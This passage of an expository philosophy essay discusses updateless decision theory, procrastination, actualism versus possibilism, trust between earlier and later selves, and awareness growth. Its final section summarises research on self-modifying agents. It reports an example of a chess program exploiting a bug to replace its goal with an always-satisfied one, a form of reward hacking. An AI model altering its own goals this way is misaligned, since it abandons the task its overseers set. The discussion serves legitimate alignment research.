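He may ask only what you would have done after seeing those same trial tosses. A policy of paying after such evidence then has an expected cost of 0.95 × $10 = $9.50 and an expected gain of 0.05 × $100 = $5, so you should refuse. Under this rule, you should pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. But he may consider everything you might have seen, and pay the $100 with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying. Being ready to pay after this evidence then raises your chance of a reward whenever the coin lands tails, whatever the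 trial tosses showed. Tails comes up half the time overall, so each $9.50 of expected cost brings an expected gain of $50, and you should pay.

A follower of UDT 1.1 therefore takes account of the trial tosses exactly when Omega does. More generally, Demski and colleagues divide the value of a response into contributions from each thing the agent might observe. If her response in one situation has almost no effect on what happens in the others, or on how likely each situation is, she will choose as if she had conditioned on what she observed. The same assumption preserved the walker's plan. UDT is therefore less strange than it first appears, because its followers differ from ordinary agents only where they see a reason to.

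Nobody has yet shown how to get the same result for an agent whose beliefs change because she has thought for longer. Demski and Martín Soto developed a version of UDT based on logical induction in 2023, but Demski and colleagues say it wasn't very good and didn't lead to a tiling theorem. The agent would need sensible expectations about statements too long for her to have considered. They conjecture that it would help to require her expected value for a sum to equal the sum of her expected values. Soto suggested also requiring that an agent who believes something of every number believe it of each particular number, however long the statement about that number is. Demski and colleagues expect that some combination of such rules will allow a version of Theorem 3 for limited reasoners.

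LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says UDT works well for well-defined problems its user thought likely from the start, but in some senses doesn't learn. As a compromise, an open-minded agent may revise the initial probabilities she uses to judge her plans, for example when she thinks of a possibility she had overlooked, without fully updating on everything she observes. Odysseus could then plan for the Sirens after Kirke told him about them, and still keep commitments that depend on how a coin might have landed.

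Demski has given less priority to perfecting decision theory and now studies trust between agents that do update, according to *Abram Demski*, MATS's page for people applying to work with him. His model has two logical inductors, one representing human progress in science and philosophy and the other representing progress in AI, and he asks when the first should trust the second.

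## When a later self should not be trusted

The theorems about updateless choice give conditions under which an agent won't want to interfere with her later self, but sometimes she should want to. She has reason to decide early if she expects a drug to ruin her judgement, if she will forget what she now knows, or if present bias will make her spend her savings. There are also grounds for distrust that don't involve drugs, forgetting or discounting.

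### The review that never gets written

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986) made Professor Procrastinate a standard example in moral philosophy. An editor invites him to review a book. He is the best person to do it and nothing would stop him from doing it, but if he accepts, he will probably never write the review. Hedden's professor, who doubted that she would finish her article, was in the same position.

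Suppose accepting the review and writing it is worth 10. Declining is worth 5, because someone less suitable will write it, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. If he would write the review with probability *p*, accepting is worth 10*p*, so he should accept only if *p* is above 0.5.

Whether he is dynamically consistent depends on why he would fail. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) describes two ways of giving in to a foreseen temptation. He may come to think, for the evening, that watching television matters more than the review. His ranking has then reversed, so he is inconsistent. Or he may still think that he should write, but watch television anyway. His rankings then agree, like those of the walker who got her sum wrong in thin air.

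Either way, he lacks self-trust relative to a device that would make him write, because the device is worth 10 and leaving the choice to his later self is worth 10*p*. Even if *p* is 0.9, he would give up as much as 1 for the device. But he has self-trust relative to declining, which removes the later choice, as long as *p* is at least 0.5. If *p* is 0.8, he should accept the invitation and also ask the editor to press him to write.

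If no such device exists, a weaker remedy, such as the side bet Hieronymi mentions, may still be better than declining. Suppose *p* is 0.3, so that accepting is worth only 3. The agent promises to give a colleague something he values at 2 if he fails, and this raises *p* to 0.7. Accepting is now worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, so he should make the bet and accept. Hieronymi thinks that even a successful strategy reveals a defect, a kind of disunity in the agent, because he has to plan around his own decision as if someone else were going to make it.

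### Ought he to accept?

Actualists hold that what a person ought to do now depends on what she would actually do later, so Procrastinate ought to decline if he wouldn't write the review. Possibilists hold that it depends on the best course open to her, so he ought to accept, because he could accept and write the review. The walker reasoned like an actualist when she foresaw that she would cross the ridge in any weather and so took the valley path.

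Possibilism and actualism each have an awkward consequence. If Procrastinate accepts, as possibilists advise, and then doesn't write, the editor gets no review, but would have got one if he had declined. A possibilist can answer that his mistake was the later failure to write. Actualism seems to let people escape their duties by being unreliable. David Enoch complains that "I'm not gonna" is barely an intelligible reply to someone who tells you to save a drowning child.

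In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White quotes this complaint and answers part of it by distinguishing present from future willingness. What a person has most reason to do may depend on what she will be willing to do later, but it can't depend on what she is willing to do at the time, which is why the reply about the child fails. Actualists and possibilists have mostly argued about what is right given all the facts, whereas White asks what a person should do given her evidence about herself.

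Some philosophers would keep predictions about one's own actions out of deliberation. Levi's slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction". Someone deciding whether to get up can't treat the likelihood that she will stay in bed as a reason for staying there, because she can prove the forecast wrong by getting up. White accepts this, but points out that it applies only to a choice one is making now, and Procrastinate's forecast is about a later choice.

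Berislav Marušić (2015) objects more broadly that a person who predicts what she will do when she should be deciding treats her action as if it were not up to her. White replies that Procrastinate can't settle the matter today, since he expects to abandon any resolution he makes. He can admit this and still accept that failing to write will be his own doing. A low *p* doesn't cancel his reasons for writing either. White imagines a criminal outside a police station who will probably walk in and straight out without confessing, but a confession may matter so much that he should go in anyway.

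Hieronymi points out that predicting one's own actions seems harmless when the prediction is favourable. For example, someone may decide to become a whistle-blower partly because she is certain that her resolve will hold. So if Procrastinate's reasoning is flawed, the flaw can't just be that he uses a prediction about himself.

### Profiting from one's own weakness

White thinks that some uses of self-prediction do evade responsibility. He compares a person who would like to phone her mother on Mother's Day, but expects to say something cruel, with Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. A friend has just told Pierre an embarrassing one. He reasons that he will let it out eventually, so he may as well do so now, while it will get a laugh. With invented values, the two cases look alike:

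| | Best course | Second best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's Day | Phone and be kind: 10 | Send an email: 5 | Phone and be cruel: 0 |
| Pierre | Keep the secret: 10 | Tell it now for a laugh: 2 | Tell it later for nothing: 0 |

If each of them has only a 10 per cent chance of carrying out the best course, starting on it has an expected value of 1. The email and telling the secret then each maximize expected value, but White approves only of the email.

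White attributes the difference to the reasons for the second-best option. The reason for the email is to spare the mother's feelings, which is also a reason to prefer a kind call to a cruel one. The laugh is a reason against keeping the secret at all, and Pierre knows that loyalty outweighs it. White therefore proposes an "anti-opportunism constraint". A person who chooses the second-best course because she expects to fail at the best one may not count any reason that also favours the second-best over the best. If Pierre can't count the laugh, he has no reason left to tell the secret now. He could justify telling it now if he expected to blurt it out later and do his friend far more harm, because limiting the harm doesn't conflict with loyalty.

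The constraint also changes Procrastinate's threshold. Suppose that, of the value of 5 assigned to declining, 4 comes from the other reviewer's work and 1 from a dinner that an enemy of the book's author will buy him if he declines. The dinner favours declining over writing the review, so the constraint bars him from counting it. If the remaining reasons add up, he should accept whenever 10*p* is above 4, which means whenever *p* is above 0.4.

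White notes that the constraint would exclude nothing if all reasons came from a single value, such as total happiness. The definition of self-trust has a similar limitation, because it gives each option one number and so can't separate the laugh from the mother's feelings. An agent who obeys the constraint will sometimes choose the option with the lower number. White concedes that a betrayal with some benefit is better than one with none, so a critic could say that Pierre's restraint only delays the betrayal and wastes the laugh. White answers that Pierre would be treating his disloyalty as a stroke of luck, which is the wrong attitude to take towards a flaw. Hieronymi prefers to say that Pierre would be acting now on what he himself thinks would be bad reasons for betraying his friend later.

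White is less sure about Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet to save $10 in case she relapses. Saving money doesn't conflict with giving up, so the constraint allows it. Yet keeping the packet makes a relapse more likely. White is inclined to think that people should prioritize supporting their own resolve over limiting the losses from failure. But he admits that expected value may alone explain why Patty should throw the packet away, since even a small increase in her chance of giving up could be worth more than $10.

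### When the later self has other values

Procrastinate may still believe in the task when the time comes to do it, but Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), worries that his ideals may fade. He is a young socialist who will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind.

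If the young man's ideals will fade, he has neither dynamic consistency nor self-trust, even though his later self needn't be weak, confused or misinformed. But this doesn't settle whether his earlier or later self should get his way. A selfish young man who feared becoming generous could sign a document that kept the land in the family, and he would lack dynamic consistency and self-trust in the same way.

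Neither man has authority over the other just because he came first or later. If coming first were enough, a child who swore never to leave her village would have authority over the adult she became. Coming later would be enough only if every change of values were an improvement. On Hedden's time-slice view, each man should act on the values he has at the time, so the young man may reasonably sign the document and the older man may reasonably try to get out of it.

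Hinchman says in *Trust and Will* that when someone forms an intention, she expects her later self to trust it, which means acting on it without first checking how reliable her judgement was. She has a claim to this trust, and so authority over her later self, only if she formed the intention with proper concern for what her later self would need. Her later self should also stop trusting the intention if good evidence appears that her earlier judgement was bad.

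Hinchman describes three voters who arrive at the polls intending to vote for the same candidate. Ally is reminded that the candidate's policies will harm her personally. She still thinks she should vote for him, but gives in and votes for his rival. She should have followed her earlier judgement. Amy hears new arguments, checks them on her phone and concludes that the rival is better. She does nothing wrong by dropping her earlier judgement. Annie hears someone describe escaping a political upbringing like her own. She can't find a mistake in her reasoning, but wonders whether she stopped thinking too soon. She has reason to ask whether she should think again.

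If the older nobleman is like Ally, and still believes that the peasants should have the land but can't bear to part with it, he has good reason to follow the young man's judgement. If he is like Amy, and has learned that moneylenders would seize the land from the peasants within a year, the young man should want him to act on that knowledge. The hardest case is an older man who knows nothing new but has come to care more about his family's position. In Hinchman's terms, the young man leaves this older man without a choice instead of asking for his trust.

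The young man may also be asking too much of his wife. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that giving it away will turn out to do harm, which would be worth −10.

| Arrangement | Value to the young man |
|---|---|
| No document, with a 40 per cent chance that his ideals survive | 0.4 × 0.9 × 10 = 3.6 |
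| His wife never agrees to revoke it | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 |
| His wife agrees only if the gift would do harm | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

A wife who could tell whether new information or new values had changed his mind would protect him against losing his ideals without making him ignore what he learns. In practice this might be difficult, since a man who wants to keep his land may easily persuade himself that the peasants are better off without it.

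### Selves who agree and still distrust each other

An agent's successive selves can end up distrusting one another even if they all want the same thing. A LessWrong post, *agents can get stuck in self distrusting equilibria*, models an agent as an endless series of agent-moments that share one utility function and discount the future exponentially. Each agent-moment knows what the earlier ones did and has beliefs about what the later ones will do. The agent is "locally rational" if each agent-moment does what is best given those beliefs.

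For an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a woman can take 0, 1 or 2 each day and discounts by a factor of 0.9 a day. Every day she expects her later selves to go on taking 1 as long as nobody takes 2, and to take 0 for ever after anyone does. Her options compare like this:

- Taking 1 today and every day after is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.
- Taking 2 today is worth 2, because she expects nothing afterwards.
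- Taking 2 every day would be worth 20, but she doesn't believe that her later selves would do it.

She therefore takes 1, and so does each of her later selves. They predict each other correctly and never find out what would have happened if one of them had taken 2. The trap also requires patience, because with a discount factor below 0.5 she would value taking 1 for ever at less than 2, and so would take the 2.

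Her selves all rank "take 2 every day" first, so she is dynamically consistent. Whether she has self-trust depends on which changes she can make. Leaving things alone is worth 10. If she forced tomorrow's self to take 2, she would expect zeros from the next day on and would get 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so she would refuse. She therefore has self-trust relative to a change to any one day's action. But she would make all her later selves take 2 if she could. If she could control only an unbroken run of days starting today, the run would have to last at least seven days for her to benefit, since taking 2 for six days is worth about 9.4 and for seven days about 10.4.

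Her later selves would not want to carry out the punishment. Suppose someone has taken 2, and the next self expects only zeros from her successors. She gets 2 by taking 2 and nothing by taking 0, so she has no reason to punish. Game theorists exclude threats like this by requiring each player's strategy to be best from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. If today's self thinks that her successors would go back to taking 1, she should take 2, which is then worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. If she thinks that they will either take 2 for ever or punish her for ever, she should take 2 when the chance that they take 2 for ever is at least 4/9.

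According to the post, the game theorists' requirement doesn't settle the matter, because people do sometimes punish when it no longer serves them. The post suggests that the threat would be credible from an agent whose whole identity was distrust of herself. A more familiar case in the post is Dean, who stays up late working because he doesn't believe he would work hard tomorrow even if he got a good night's sleep. Giving up a diet entirely after one slice of cake may be closer to the punishment in the model.

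The post's proposed remedy also relies on identity. A recovering alcoholic who thinks of herself as sober doesn't have to calculate how one drink would affect her later selves' expectations. Such a shared self-image might let an agent's selves rely on each other without working out what each believes about the rest. This is still a conjecture, and the post has no theorem to support it. An identity can also keep a bad pattern going, as Dean's idea of himself as a hard worker does.

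### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The woman taking 1 each day at least knows everything that could happen. Odysseus didn't know about the Sirens until Kirke warned him, so before then he had no complete plan that a later ranking could agree or disagree with. Dynamic consistency therefore needs a new definition for an agent whose decision tree may grow.

Requiring an agent to keep to her old plan and ignore whatever she has newly thought of would make her dynamically consistent. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* calls such an agent "closed-minded". But her plan may leave out something important, or it may stop making sense, for example if she discovers a rule that forbids the action it prescribes.

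An open-minded agent instead follows the plan that her revised initial probabilities recommend. One could call her consistent for doing so, but this is a weaker test than the original, because it uses the ranking her later self decides she ought to have made rather than the one she really made.

LessWrong illustrates the difference with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice faces a driver who predicts her perfectly and chooses first. She loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves and he keeps going, and nothing if he swerves. She plans to keep going whatever he does, because a driver who foresees this will swerve.

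Then he keeps going, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never swerve. Suppose she now thinks she should have given such drivers a probability of 0.3 from the start. The plan to keep going is then worth 0.3 × (−10) = −3, and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves. She would swerve at any probability above 0.1.

But an ordinary driver can exploit this. If he predicts that Alice will swerve once she has thought of reckless drivers, he will keep going to make her think of them. She then loses 1 to a driver who would have given way to a closed-minded Alice. The LessWrong post concludes that no agent can always follow the plan she now thinks was best from the start and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. It recommends following that plan, which seems right if Alice endorses her new probabilities. To be safe from exploitation, she would have to plan as if reckless drivers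 didn't exist, and she might meet one.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for setting the new probabilities, called reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of something new, the possibilities she already knew about should keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the walker gives a storm a probability of 0.4 and dry weather 0.6, and then hears that a snowstorm, which she had never considered, could also close the ridge. The rule doesn't determine how much probability she should give to snow, but if she gives it 0.1, she should give 0.36 to the kind of storm she had in mind and 0.54 to dry weather, which keeps their ratio at two to three.

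In 2021, Anna Mahtani objected that a new idea may itself be evidence about the old ones, as did Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson. If the walker hears of a local wind that often turns a clear morning into a storm, just learning that it exists may make storms more likely relative to dry weather. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe conditioning as a conservative rule because it leaves alone any belief that the new information doesn't directly affect, and they ask whether this conservatism can extend to newly conceived possibilities. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson thinks the ordinary theory can handle such possibilities unamended. Many philosophers had thought this would require a defective catch-all hypothesis, such as "something I haven't thought of happens".

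Self-trust is easier to state, because an agent can value a later choice without listing the situations in which she might make it. Suppose a captain can fix her course now or leave the choice to her later self. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of meeting something she can't yet imagine. A fixed course would be worth 0 in that case and 10 otherwise, so its expected value is 8. Her later self would get 9 on an ordinary voyage, because she sometimes dithers, and perhaps 6 on a strange one. Leaving the choice is then worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4, so she should leave it. But if she expects to panic on a strange voyage and get only 3, leaving the choice is worth 7.8, and she should fix the course now.

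She can't check these figures against a list of possible surprises, so they have to come from her general record of dealing with them.

A LessWrong post suggests three reasons why an open-minded agent might still want to close her mind. Revising her plans may take too much computation, or lead her to beliefs or preferences that she doesn't now endorse. Other people may treat her better, as the ordinary driver would, if they know her plan is fixed. In each case she would lack self-trust relative to becoming closed-minded.

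### Trust without good grounds

An agent can also trust or approve a later self too readily, as the woman with the letter did in the procrastination paradox. Even an agent that judges each change to itself almost perfectly may end up with a successor it should not have trusted.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* considers an agent that can change its policy or its goals at every step. The paper finds that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent foresees how each change will affect its later behaviour and judges the results by its present goals. In its example, a chess program rewarded for winning discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that is always fully satisfied. If it valued each future by the goals it would have in that future, it would make the change and stop trying to win. A program that foresaw the lost games and judged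 them by its present goals would reject the change. The young nobleman likewise judged his older self by the ideals he held in his youth.

An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), had already argued that an agent won't choose to modify its utility function. But its agent modifies itself only for a strict gain in value, so this shows only that at least one best policy leaves the agent unchanged. The later paper proves that every best policy leaves the agent essentially unchanged. This is more reassuring, because an agent might otherwise pick a best policy that did change it.

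This result assumes that the agent always chooses a best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* examines agents that only come close. Its "ε-optimiser" may choose an action whose expected discounted value is up to ε below the best available. Suppose a self-modification will cause a loss of *L* at step *t*, measured in value at that step. With a discount factor of γ, the loss counts today as only γ^(*t* − 1) × *L*. The agent may accept it as long as this is no more than ε, so *L* can be as large as

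ε / γ^(*t* − 1),

up to the most that the agent could possibly lose.

Suppose γ is 0.9, each step is worth at most 1, and ε is 0.1. The agent could lose at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The possible loss is 0.1 at step 1, about 1 at step 23, and the full 10 from step 45 onwards. An agent with the same ε that couldn't modify itself would never be more than 0.1 below the best available.

Dynamic consistency guarantees only that an agent's ranking of policies stays the same over time, so it doesn't stop the agent from neglecting how it will act later. An agent that discounts exponentially ranks a good policy for step 45 above a useless one at both step 1 and step 45, but a difference of 10 at step 45 can be worth less than 0.1 at step 1. If the agent ignores small differences at step 1, it may be ignoring what will later be the whole value of its future.

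If an agent optimises perfectly, the loss from mistaken knowledge has a limit that doesn't grow with time. Suppose such an agent is wrong by up to 0.005 about the utility of each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can lose at most 2 × 0.005/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, whether at step 1 or at step 100. Losses from errors about the environment, or about how much to discount, are also limited in this way. The agent never makes a change that looks worse by its own slightly wrong standards, so its original error doesn't build up.

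The growing loss is a worst case. The paper proves that a loss nearly this large can happen, not that it usually does, and it assumes that the agent can make any change to itself at any time. By the agent's own discounted values, the loss is at most ε and so isn't a problem. It matters if someone cares about step 45 as much as step 1 and the discounting was only a convenience, for instance because planning far ahead takes too much computation.

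The paper leaves open whether an agent that knew it made small errors would be more careful about changing itself. But it points out that, in its model, any reasoning by the agent about its own errors is subject to errors of the same size.
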